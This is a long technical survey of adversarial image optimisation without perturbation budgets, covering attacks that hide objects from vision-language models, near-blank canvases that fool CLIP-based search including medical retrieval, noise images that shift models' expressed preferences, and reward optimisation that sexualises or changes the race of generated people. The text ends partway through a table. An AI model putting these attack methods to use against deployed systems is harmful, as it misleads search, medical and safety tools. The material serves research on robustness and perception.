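
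Their full method does not project the image back into the budget, because the planned step sizes add up to exactly ε. With a budget of 8 levels and 100 planned steps, it stopped after 34 steps on average, and the largest change to any value was one level. The change was this small because the early steps are the smallest. If each step's size is proportional to its position in the sequence, the first 34 of 100 steps cover only about 12 per cent of the total, or 0.94 levels. The stopping rule therefore determined how far these images moved, and the declared budget was eight times larger than the attack needed.

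Many attackers have reasons to continue after the first success. A picture that barely fools one model may not fool another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 study of targeted attacks meant to carry over to unseen models. Researchers had thought such attacks very difficult, partly because they had run them for only a few iterations. With enough iterations, even simple methods carried over well. Attackers who want to push a rating as high as possible also have no set score at which to stop.

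### Losses that flatten and logits that keep rising

The choice of target score also affects how long an attack keeps changing the image. If the attack raises the logarithm of the chosen category's probability p, and there is only one rival, the slope with respect to the category's lead in logits is 1 − p. That is 0.5 when the two are level, 0.0025 at a lead of 6 and 0.000045 at a lead of 10. Under plain gradient ascent, the steps at a lead of 10 are about 11,000 times shorter than when the two are level, if nothing else has changed. *S4ST* (2024) derives the same effect for any number of categories. The usual remedy is to raise the chosen category's logit instead, because its slope does not shrink as p rises.

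In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) plotted attacks on ResNet-50 for 50 images, using either the usual classification loss or the raw logit as the score. With the classification loss, the chosen category's logit rose sharply in the first few iterations. Its lead over the other categories then levelled off at about 10, and afterwards all the logits fell together. With the raw logit, both the logit and the lead kept rising. These attacks had an L-infinity budget, so the curves don't show how far an unlimited run would go.

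A loss that flattens out slows an unlimited run but never quite stops it. Wu and colleagues restate a known result for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with this type of loss. When a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent makes the parameters grow forever, while their direction settles. Weights and pixel values play symmetrical roles in a linear score, so the same would happen to an image if pixel values had no limits. The lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a lead of 10 to a lead of 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10 did, so in practice the image stops moving.

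That brake depends on steps that shrink with the gradient. The size of a sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so the image moves as fast where the loss is almost flat as where it is steep. Adam is in between, because its average of past squared gradients shortens the steps for a while after the gradient falls. Once the average adjusts, the steps can return to full length.

### An attack without a budget that kept its images close

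Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, ran the same attack with and without a budget. To protect privacy, they wanted to hide an object in a photograph from a vision-language model while leaving the rest of the picture intelligible to it. In such models, an attention mechanism determines how much each patch of the image contributes to the model's account of the whole. The attack reduced both the attention given to the patches around the object and the size of the numbers that those patches pass on.

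The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and set no limit on the change. Another experiment added L-infinity budgets of 20/255 and 0.2. The table shows the share of images in which the model still detected the object, along with two computed measures of similarity to the original, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS compares the images' features inside a neural network. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

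| Model | Budget | Object still detected (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8 | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | none | 6.1 | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 20/255 | 39.6 | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP | none | 10.5 | 0.864 | 0.127 |

On both models, the images made without a budget were closer to their originals than those made with a budget of 0.2 (51 levels). They were further from their originals than images made with a budget of 20 levels, but the attack failed much more often at 20 levels. These comparisons use averages of computed measures, not viewers' judgements, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say that the changes tend to be visible in uniform areas.

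A budget only rules images out, so removing it cannot by itself lead an attack to an image closer to the original. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that a change's visibility depends on the texture around it, and that a high uniform budget leads to poor solutions with visible changes in flat areas. But those solutions were still available without a budget, so this doesn't explain why the attack didn't end at one of them. The reason is probably how the search ran.

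One possible explanation is the stopping rule. Each run lasted at most 1,500 steps and ended as soon as the model no longer detected the object, or earlier if progress stalled. A run that succeeds quickly leaves the image close to the original, whereas one that keeps failing may change it as much as the budget allows. *Fast is better than free* (2020) observed that PGD perturbations tend to end up near the edge of the budget, and a budget of 0.2 allows large changes. On BLIP2-T5, the attack failed more often with the 0.2 budget than without one. On Instruct-BLIP, it failed less often with the budget, yet the images were much worse, so failed runs cannot be the whole explanation.

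Step size may also have helped limit the change. The paper's text specifies Adam with α = 0.001, although its algorithm listing shows sign steps. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an Adam run that ended before about step 200 would have stayed within 0.2 even without a budget, but 1,500 steps could have reached any image. The listing, however, clips values to between 0 and 255. On that scale, 1,500 steps would add up to only 1.5 levels, too little to explain an SSIM below that of the 20-level budget. No experiment in the paper varies only the step size or only the stopping rule.

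Changing the target score had a large effect on how closely the altered image resembled the original. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lowered attention either in only the first layer of the model's image encoder or in the first several layers together. On BLIP2-T5, with no perturbation budget, images from the one-layer version had an average SSIM of 0.488. With 24 layers, the average was 0.893 and the model detected fewer of the objects. On Instruct-BLIP, SSIM rose from 0.541 to 0.864, but the share of objects detected also rose, from 6.0 to 10.5 per cent. With 32 layers, SSIM reached 0.984 on both models, but the attack mostly failed. The researchers chose 24 layers as a compromise that took image quality into account, although the attack's objective did not include closeness to the original.

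They also ran an older attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), which makes the encoder's features for chosen patches as unlike the original's as possible. Its target score refers to the source image but rewards moving away from it. They gave PRM the same step limit and early-stopping strategy as their own attack. On BLIP2-T5, removing PRM's usual budget lowered its average SSIM from 0.987 to 0.776, but lowered the share of objects detected only from 19.6 to 14.3 per cent. On LLaVA, a third model, SSIM fell from 0.986 to 0.670, below the 0.7 threshold that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues use to count an image as a failure. Without a budget, an image can end up far from its source, as PRM's did, but it does not have to. On BLIP2-T5, changing only the target score raised the average SSIM from 0.488 to 0.893.

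## What an image optimised without a limit comes to look like

Very different pictures can have the same score. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, reduces the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image to an embedding of 512 numbers, which it compares with the caption's embedding to compute the score. Keeping the image's embedding fixed puts only 512 conditions on the 150,528 values, so any image can be changed slightly in at least 150,016 independent directions with almost no effect on its embedding. Fort and Whitaker (2025) point out in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that the images sharing an embedding include both recognisable pictures and patterns that look like noise.

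The score does not favour either kind. Which one the attacker gets depends on the starting image, the model's gradients and the parametrisation, which is how the attacker writes the image as adjustable numbers. The search may end in noise or a few scattered marks. It may also end in a picture with visible features of the target class, or in a natural-looking picture that differs from the starting image.

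### Noise and sparse marks

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set out to make images that a classifier would label with high confidence although people saw no such object in them. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random, keeps those with higher scores and repeats. One version started from random noise and altered each pixel value independently. For a network that read handwritten digits, it soon produced static that the network assigned to a digit with 99.99 per cent confidence. It worked less well on an ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was about 22 per cent, although 45 of the 1,000 categories had an image above 99 per cent.

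The other version evolved a formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give smooth, regular patterns. The classifier's median confidence on ImageNet reached 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds. Some patterns contained a feature of the target, such as yellow and black stripes for a school bus, without showing the whole object. Both versions raised the same classifier's confidence, so the difference between static and regular patterns came from how each version encoded the image.

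Later models have the same weakness, and the image can stay almost blank. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started from a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. Their search makes 50,000 proposals, each a random replacement for one pixel value that it has not yet edited. It keeps a replacement only if the image's embedding moves closer to a chosen target, so it uses the similarity score but no gradients.

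The score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For CLIP, the target was the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a irish water spaniel", or the average embedding of five human-written captions of one photograph. For DINOv3, which learned from images without text, the target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of one category. The table gives mean similarities to the target, the share of pixel values changed, and how often the edited canvas was closer to its own target than to any of 999 others.

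| Model and targets | White canvas | Real images | Edited canvas | Values changed (%) | Own target closest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet categories | 0.176 | 0.267 | 0.331 | 0.29 | 94.1 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.177 | 0.340 | 0.351 | 0.28 | 87.6 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet categories | −0.036 | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.61 | 85.8 |

With CLIP, white squares with a few hundred coloured specks matched category names such as "Irish water spaniel" better, on average, than real photographs did. With DINOv3, the photographs had the higher mean, but the squares had the higher median, at 0.637 against 0.610. When Gupta and colleagues placed the same number of specks at random, the results stayed near chance.

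No term in the objective keeps the canvas white, and the search's 50,000 proposals could have changed a third of all the values. On the ImageNet categories with CLIP, however, it accepted only about 437 proposals, fewer than one in a hundred, because the rest did not raise the score. Most of the canvas therefore stayed white. The result is very close to its source by the L-0 norm, but the source is a blank square, so this closeness does not make the picture look like a spaniel.

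These images also differ from faint versions of real photographs. Gupta and colleagues blended each edited canvas with a real photograph of its target in 100 small steps. Similarity to the target often fell sharply at first and recovered only as the blend approached the photograph, so the two pictures tend to be at separate peaks of the similarity score. The specks worked only on the model they were made for and were sensitive to transformations of the image, which is consistent with a match that depends on exact pixel values.

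Search systems that rank pictures by similarity can return such canvases in place of real evidence. With BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images, canvases without anatomy had a mean similarity of 0.51 to radiology reports, compared with 0.41 for the X-rays that the reports described. In one demonstration, a canvas ranked above the real X-rays in the search results, and the vision-language model that received it could not complete its task.

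### The Center for AI Safety's preference images

In 2026, optimising images for a different score again produced static. *AI Wellbeing*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes images of 256 by 256 pixels that researchers there optimised to raise or lower a score for a model's expressed preferences. They had models choose between pairs of experiences, such as two tasks or two inputs, and fitted the score to the choices. They called the high-scoring inputs euphorics and the low-scoring ones dysphorics. The score summarises only what the models choose, and *AI Wellbeing* notes that current AI systems are not necessarily conscious.

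The optimised images look like fine-grained noise to people. The models' descriptions of the high-scoring ones include kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. Their descriptions of the low-scoring ones include distorted faces, blood and crawling ants.

The search reportedly started from random visual noise rather than a photograph, according to *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), a news article that quotes the researcher Richard Ren. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the noise was uniform and that the optimiser, a variant of Adam called AdamW, ran for 500 steps. On the model Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the preference score began near −2, passed that of the best natural image at around step 75 and levelled off near +4.5.

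The same summary misleadingly explains the method with the usual account of adversarial examples, in which each pixel changes too little for the eye to notice. That account fits Szegedy's altered photographs, but these images started from static, not from a picture of a kitten or a baby, so an image that stayed close to its starting point would still look like static. At Adam's default step size, 500 steps could normally move a pixel value by at most about half its range, so some of the original static would remain. Larger steps could overwrite all of it, but the preference score doesn't reward smooth surfaces or clean outlines, so new static could replace it.

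The images also scored highly on measures that the researchers had not optimised. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that when models ranked 30 images together with 644 text descriptions, they placed the euphoric images above 97 to 100 per cent of the texts, including ones about a cure for cancer and the end of world hunger. The models' ratings of their own state rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their free-form answers became more positive. When models could choose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, three Qwen models picked the one that led to euphoric images 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. But an image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another, so the static carries information that a particular model uses and people cannot read.

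### Features of the target class

Optimising the pixels without a limit usually produces static if the model has had ordinary training, but training the model on attacked images changes the result. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed the gradients of image classifiers as pictures. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges and outlines of objects for networks trained against PGD. When the researchers attacked the PGD-trained networks and allowed large changes to the pixels, the altered images began to look like members of the wrong class, while the same attack on ordinary networks gave noisy versions of the original.

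They explained the difference with a simple model of classification. The correct answer y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y, for example, 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is an independent random number with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. That mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches y 99.87 per cent of the time. This is more accurate than the strong feature, so ordinary training favours using the weak ones.

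If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, they can shift each weak feature by 0.06 against the correct answer. The average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y and gives the correct answer only 0.13 per cent of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it keeps its sign and is still right 95 per cent of the time.

Training on attacked examples makes the classifier give up the weak features. In a linear score, a weight w_j on a weak feature adds ηw_j to the correct answer's lead on average, and the worst attack takes away ε|w_j|. With ε = 2η, the net effect is

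ηw_j − 2η|w_j| ≤ −η|w_j|,

so any weight other than zero does harm. Weight stays only on a feature whose signal is larger than the attacker's budget. The classifier loses nearly five points of accuracy on unaltered data, but its gradient now points only along the strong feature. To change the answer, an attacker has to turn that feature from −1 to +1, a change more than 30 times the budget.

In a photograph, the weak features correspond to faint patterns spread over many pixels. The strong ones correspond to things like stripes, outlines and large patches of colour, which a small change to each pixel cannot reverse. People also recognise objects by many of these strong features. Gradient ascent on a robust model therefore has to add visible stripes to raise the score for "zebra".

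Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from a blurry random image with the typical colours and layout of a class, then raised the class's score by PGD on a robust network. The results contained recognisable animals and objects. The same procedure added zebra stripes to a horse in a photograph. They limited the L-2 size of the change, so these were bounded attacks, but the limits were far too large to keep the change invisible. Raising the limit mostly adds noise on an ordinary network, but on a robust one it adds more features of the target class.

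Most large models produce the ordinary kind of gradient. Fort and Whitaker wrote in 2025 that dedicated training had improved robustness on small datasets but that no solution had emerged at scale. They found another way to get recognisable pictures without changing the model.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker changed the parametrisation. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they wrote the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture up to a full grid with one colour per pixel:

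I = ½ + ½ tanh( resize(P₁) + … + resize(P₂₂₄) ),

where P_r is a grid of r by r colours and "resize" enlarges it to the size of the picture. The tanh keeps every value between 0 and 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The search for a picture that matches a caption then works as follows:

1. Compute the caption's CLIP embedding, which serves as the target.
2. Build the image from its layers. The researchers made it 336 pixels wide and high to leave a margin around the final 224 by 224 picture.
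3. Cut out 32 versions of the image, each shifted at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise to them.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of each version to the caption. The researchers averaged the gradients over three CLIP models, although one is enough.
5. Adjust all the layers at once by gradient ascent.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 100 steps and crop the centre.

The layers matter because a coarse value controls many pixels. Suppose resizing copies each value of the 28 by 28 layer to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients of its 64 pixels. If those gradients are equal in size and have the same sign, the sum is 64 times a single pixel's gradient. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 8 times a single pixel's. Under plain gradient ascent, changes that brighten or darken a whole block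 therefore grow much faster than static.

The four-pixel classifier shows how much this can alter the result. With free pixels, one step of gradient ascent changes the pixels in proportion to the cat score's weights, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the second pixel gets darker. If each pixel is instead written as its own value plus a value shared by all four, the shared value's gradient is the sum of the weights, 1.8, and one step changes the pixels in the proportions 2.0, 1.3, 1.9 and 3.8. All four pixels now get brighter, including the second, even though brightening that pixel lowers the cat score. The score still rises overall, but only about three quarters as much as with free pixels for the same L-2 length of change.

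The random shifts and noise have a similar effect. A pattern that raises the score only when every pixel is exactly in place fails in most of the 32 versions, so it contributes little to the average gradient. According to Fort and Whitaker, neither the layers nor these alterations were sufficient alone. They compared three pictures made for the same purpose. Optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the layers as well gave a natural-looking one.

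They also measured the balance of coarse and fine detail. In natural photographs, the power at each spatial frequency falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so detail twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. Random static has equal power at every frequency. A picture made with the layers followed the natural pattern, although neither the CLIP score nor any other term explicitly required it. This match rules out ordinary static, but it does not guarantee that a picture looks real, since many unnatural images share the pattern.

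The layers do not remove every unwanted solution. CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of the caption, so an image optimised to show a volcano may end up with "volcano" written across it. Written words are smooth and clean enough to pass through a multi-scale parametrisation, so Fort and Whitaker had to discourage them by changing the score itself, giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target.

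The search could also start from a photograph. In the examples, it covered a scene with snow, changed the surface of a road and put a volcano in the background, while keeping the general layout of the scene. Anyone comparing the two pictures would see the difference at once, but the new one need not look like an attack. These edits change what the photograph shows more than faint adversarial noise would.

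This method works on unmodified CLIP models, so a change of parametrisation can turn static into a volcano for one kind of score. The static in the Center for AI Safety's preference images is therefore poor evidence that models prefer static itself. It may result mostly from starting with noise and adjusting pixels freely.

### Image generators and the people they depict

An attacker can restrict the search further by letting an image generator draw every candidate. The generator G takes a text prompt p and a list of random numbers n, called the noise vector, and returns a picture. The attacker leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts only the noise vector:

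maximise R(G(n, p), p) over n.

R is often a reward model, which developers train to predict how much people will like a picture or how well it fits the prompt. The generator draws every candidate, so each one usually looks like a normal picture. But the objective does not compare the candidates with the first picture, and the generator can draw many different people for the same prompt.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied what this does to the people in the images. It used ReNO, an existing method of this kind, with three fast generators and several reward models. ReNO adds a term that regularises the noise vector, but that term does not require the person in the image to stay the same. In one experiment, the prompts specified race and gender, for example a Black woman holding a phone. The researchers compared each first image with its optimised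 version, using an automatic classifier for sexual content and the share of the visible body that was bare skin.

PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated images, had the largest effect. It raised the share of images classified as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. In some image sequences, the person loses clothes or moves into a sexualised pose as the score rises. The optimisation changed the overall structure of these images even though they already fit their prompts, contrary to a common assumption among researchers.

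In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images of people from particular groups, using prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender, such as one about a doctor in a hospital. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80 per cent of the images of Black people were classified as showing White people after optimisation. More than 39 per cent of the images labelled female changed to male with ImageReward, and more than 26 per cent did with CLIP. These figures describe how people in synthetic images appear, and the researchers acknowledge that such categories simplify identity, but the changes are far too large to count as retouching the same person.

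The reward models' scores help explain the direction of the drift. The researchers scored sets of matched images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked those of Black people last. For pictures of people at work, the scores also followed the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. If changing the person raises the score and the prompt allows it, the gradient can point toward that change. A generator keeps out the static that could appear if pixels could change freely, so the remaining ways to raise the score include changes of clothing, pose and identity.

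A higher reward also doesn't necessarily mean that a given viewer likes the picture more. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each one. They then tested how well reward models could predict which of two images a person had rated higher, using people whose ratings were not used in training. HPSv3, the best general model, was right 64.3 per cent of the time. LAION's aesthetic predictor, an older model, was right 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used information about the viewer reached 66.3 per cent.

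Maerten and colleagues used their own model to improve pictures by rewriting the prompt, so every candidate was an ordinary output of the generator. In a user study, people preferred images optimised for their own taste to images optimised for someone else or with existing methods. The choice of score therefore affects whether people like the result, even when every candidate looks natural, but the study does not establish that optimising a general reward makes pictures worse than leaving them alone. The researchers also warn that reward models trained on the output of older generators may steer newer generators towards the same visual flaws.

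## Noticing a difference: human detection and pixel norms

In the strictest sense, an altered image looks like the original if people cannot see any difference. Vision scientists measure this with the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer reports seeing. The same person may notice a faint change on one trial and miss it on the next, so experimenters run many trials with changes of different strengths and define the threshold by a success rate. In a common version, the observer sees a picture with and without the change and says which one is altered. Guessing gives 50 per cent correct answers, and the threshold is the strength at which the observer gets 75 per cent right.

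A pixel norm would capture the limit of human detection if, for a given picture, people could see every change above a certain size and none below it. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) cite earlier work against this assumption and write that closeness in an L-p norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

### Stripes and specks

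Suppose an image of 224 by 224 pixels is filled with black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black column white and every white column black. All 150,528 colour values change by 1, the most that a value can change, so the L-0 norm of the change is 150,528, the L-infinity norm is 1 and the L-2 norm is √150,528 ≈ 388. No two valid images of this size can be further apart under any L-p norm. Yet a person who looks from one to the other sees the same fine stripes. To find the difference, they would have to check the colour of the outermost column, or switch between the two images in the same place on a screen and watch for a flicker.

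Replacing the stripes with a uniform mid-grey changes every value by only 0.5. The grey square is half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are in both the L-2 and L-infinity norms, even though it has no stripes.

Two changes with the same norm can also look very different. An L-p norm depends only on the sizes of the changes to individual values, so moving those changes to other pixels or reversing their signs doesn't affect it. Darkening the bicycle's saddle lowered 1,800 values by 0.3. Suppose someone instead picks 1,800 values at random from the whole photograph, skipping any below 0.3, and lowers each by 0.3. Every L-p norm is the same as before, but the saddle keeps its colour and about 1,800 coloured specks are scattered across the picture.

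### Why visibility depends on the picture

People see patterns mainly by their contrast, the difference between light and dark areas relative to the average brightness. How much contrast they need depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. One degree is about the width of one centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away. For patterns of equal size, sensitivity to contrast peaks at a middle frequency and falls for finer and coarser patterns. The peak frequency depends on how far the pattern is from the centre of gaze, according to *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*.

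The frequency of a perturbation therefore depends on the display as well as the file. On a monitor with four pixels per millimetre, viewed from 57 centimetres, one degree covers 40 pixels, so noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has 20 cycles per degree. Displaying the image at twice the width leaves the perturbation's norm unchanged but halves its frequency to 10 cycles per degree, where people generally need less contrast to see a pattern.

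Visibility also depends on what else is in the same part of the picture. A strong texture can hide a faint pattern, an effect called masking. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a pattern when the mask, a second pattern shown with it, had 40 per cent contrast than when it had 15 per cent. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* demonstrates that the same patch of noise appears fainter as the contrast of a similar noisy background increases.

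Masking depends on phase as well as similarity. Phase describes where the light and dark parts of a target fall relative to those of its background. If they line up, the target increases the local contrast and stands out. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports experiments in which observers looked for targets blended into natural images. Because of phase, they were most sensitive to the targets that most resembled their backgrounds. By changing only the phase, the researchers could make a target easy to see or undetectable.

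An L-infinity budget allows each pixel value to change by up to the same amount in a clear sky as in long grass, although noise is much harder to see in the grass.

### Distortions of equal length

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, searched for the most and least visible distortions of a given L-2 length. They started from a model of vision, a function f that converts an image x into a list of responses. Take a small distortion αu, where u has an L-2 length of 1 and α sets the strength. It moves the responses by about

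α√(uᵀJu), with J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x).

Here ∂f/∂x is a table of the rates at which each response changes with each pixel value. In this approach, an observer can reliably notice a distortion once it moves the responses by a distance β, which is far enough to stand out from the noise in the visual system. If a direction u is an eigenvector of J, meaning that multiplying u by J only rescales it by a factor λ, then the predicted threshold along u is β/√λ. People should most easily notice a distortion along the eigenvector with the largest λ and have the most trouble seeing one along the eigenvector with the smallest λ.

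Suppose a model of two neighbouring pixels responds ten times as strongly when both brighten as when one brightens and the other darkens by the same amount. The eigenvalues then have a ratio of 100 to 1, so people should notice the joint brightening at a tenth of the strength they need to notice the opposing change. But the two changes, (a, a) and (a, −a), have the same size under every L-p norm.

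Berardino and colleagues made such pairs of distortions for six photographs and tested them on people. On each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. The researchers varied the distortion's strength, α, over 120 trials per distortion to find the value at which the observer was right 75 per cent of the time. Ten observers judged distortions derived from VGG16, an image classifier, and 19 judged distortions from models fitted to people's ratings of image quality.

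Detection thresholds varied substantially between distortions of the same L-2 length, as *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) notes in a summary of the experiment, so L-2 length does not determine visibility. The largest gaps between thresholds came from models with local gain control, a process found in the early visual system. It divides each response by nearby brightness or contrast, so the same change has less effect in a busy area than in a plain one. One of these models, with 12 adjustable parameters, predicted ratings of ordinary distortions about as well as a generic neural network with 436,908 (correlations of 0.82 and 0.86, respectively). On the new distortions, the small model was much better at predicting what people could see.

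This matters for adversarial perturbations because attackers also find them by optimisation. A measure that agrees with people about blur and compression may still fail on a change found this way.

### A test of every norm at once

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, directly tested the assumption behind norm budgets, that pixel norms match human perception. Of the 32 papers on attacks they had looked at, 27 used pixel norms. A fifth of these 27 assumed the match without evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason for their choice.

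They stated the assumption as a hypothesis about a typical observer. There is one value of p that works for all images, and each image x has its own threshold r(x), such that

the observer notices a change δ exactly when ‖δ‖ₚ ≥ r(x).

The threshold may differ between a panda and a cat, but p may not. Two testable predictions follow:

- For any one photograph, all changes that are only just noticeable have the same L-p norm. Testing this requires choosing a value of p.
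- If two changes to a photograph alter the same number of values, s, and each alters every one of them by a levels, both have the norm a·s^(1/p). They should therefore become noticeable at the same a. This holds for every p above 0, so a single failure rules out all of these norms.

The experiment applied ten kinds of change to each of three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all 299 by 299 pixels. Eight changed a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts, raising those below 128 and lowering the rest so that none left the valid range. The other two added noise from FGSM and PGD attacks on an image classifier. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They could also step back, as far as the original. For the eight simpler changes, they could give up if they still saw no difference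 after 128 levels.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online. To find out who was paying attention, they included four trials in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They kept only the 42 participants who responded between steps 18 and 22 on all four.

The clearest result came from the cat picture. One change altered 288 red values scattered over the picture, and another altered 288 around the eyes. Participants noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37, probably because people look at the eyes first. No L-p norm can account for this difference, because both changes altered the same number of values.

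Colour also affected detection. In the panda image, participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 57.5 levels. When the 288 values were instead the red, green and blue values of 96 scattered pixels, they noticed the change at 31 levels.

The table gives the median just-noticeable change for each of five ways of altering the panda, measured in levels under several norms. The L-1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to pixel values. If a norm measured visibility correctly, its column would have the same number in every row.

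| Change to the panda | Values changed | L-infinity | L-1 | L-2 | L-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 16,600 | 976 | 380 |
| All three colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 8,900 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 184,000 | 1,050 | 188 |
| FGSM noise over the whole image | about 268,000 | 4 | 1,070,000 | 2,070 | 258 |
| Lower contrast over the whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,550,000 | 4,920 | 613 |
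| Largest divided by smallest | | 14 | 285 | 9 | 3 |

The FGSM row is calculated from the median L-1 norm that Sen and colleagues report, 1,068,581, or almost exactly 4 levels per value. The last kind of change made dark values lighter and light values darker. Each of these two changes altered practically every value by a uniform amount, but people noticed the FGSM noise at less than half the size of the other change.

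The results for the central square also conflict with the norms. For any finite p, altering more values by the same amount gives a larger L-p norm, so if these norms tracked what people notice, people would notice a change to the whole image at a smaller size than a change to the square alone. Under the L-infinity norm, they would notice both at the same size. In the panda image, they noticed the change to the square at a median of 6 levels and the change to the whole image at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the black and white fur made the edge of the square stand out.

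The L-0 norm fails to predict what people notice because it ignores the size of the changes. Participants noticed most sets of altered values only when the changes exceeded a certain size, whereas under the L-0 norm a given set would be either always visible or never visible. When only one red value changed, many participants gave up at 128 levels, half the full range.

To find the best approximation, Sen and colleagues pooled the just-noticeable images for each photograph, leaving out the trials on which people gave up. They scaled each measure by its value for the photograph itself and compared how much the results varied. The L-3 norm varied less than every other pixel norm and alternative they tried, including SSIM. It falls between the L-1 and L-infinity norms in how much the number of altered values matters. Under the L-1 norm, altering twice as many values should halve the just-noticeable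 change in each. Halving it takes eight times as many values under the L-3 norm, while the number makes no difference under the L-infinity norm.

Even the L-3 norm varies by a factor of more than three in the table. The evidence for p = 3 also comes from only three photographs, so another set might favour a different p. The case against all norms is much stronger because it needs only one reliable counterexample.

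Salamati and colleagues had people judge similarity during the attack instead of choosing a norm. Their search generated candidate images in batches. A participant picked the images that looked closest to the original, and those picks guided the next batch. About ten such choices were enough to find an image that the classifier got wrong. The method also worked on networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, where it found misclassified images that looked the same as the original. Robustness within a pixel-norm bound therefore does not guarantee robustness to every change that people miss.

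### Detection rates at 8/255

Sen and colleagues' participants could return to the original at any time, but most people who come across an attacked image have never seen the original. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images explained by intrinsic position uncertainty* raises the same point about experiments that show a picture with and without a target, because people rarely get to make that comparison under natural conditions.

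Three recent studies tested people on whole attacked images at 8/255, with results ranging from 27 to more than 80 per cent. Redgrave and Czajka found the highest rate, using photographs of birds (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025). Xu, Kamath and colleagues used pairs of face photographs (*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, 2025). Zhao, Li and colleagues found the lowest rate, using an equal mix of altered and clean images (*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, 2026).

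| Study | Viewers | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 people | One image: perturbed or not? | most altered images found | over 80% of altered images found | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | 26 people | Two images side by side: which is perturbed, or are they the same? | 35% of pairs correct | 60.8% of pairs correct | 88.3% of pairs correct |
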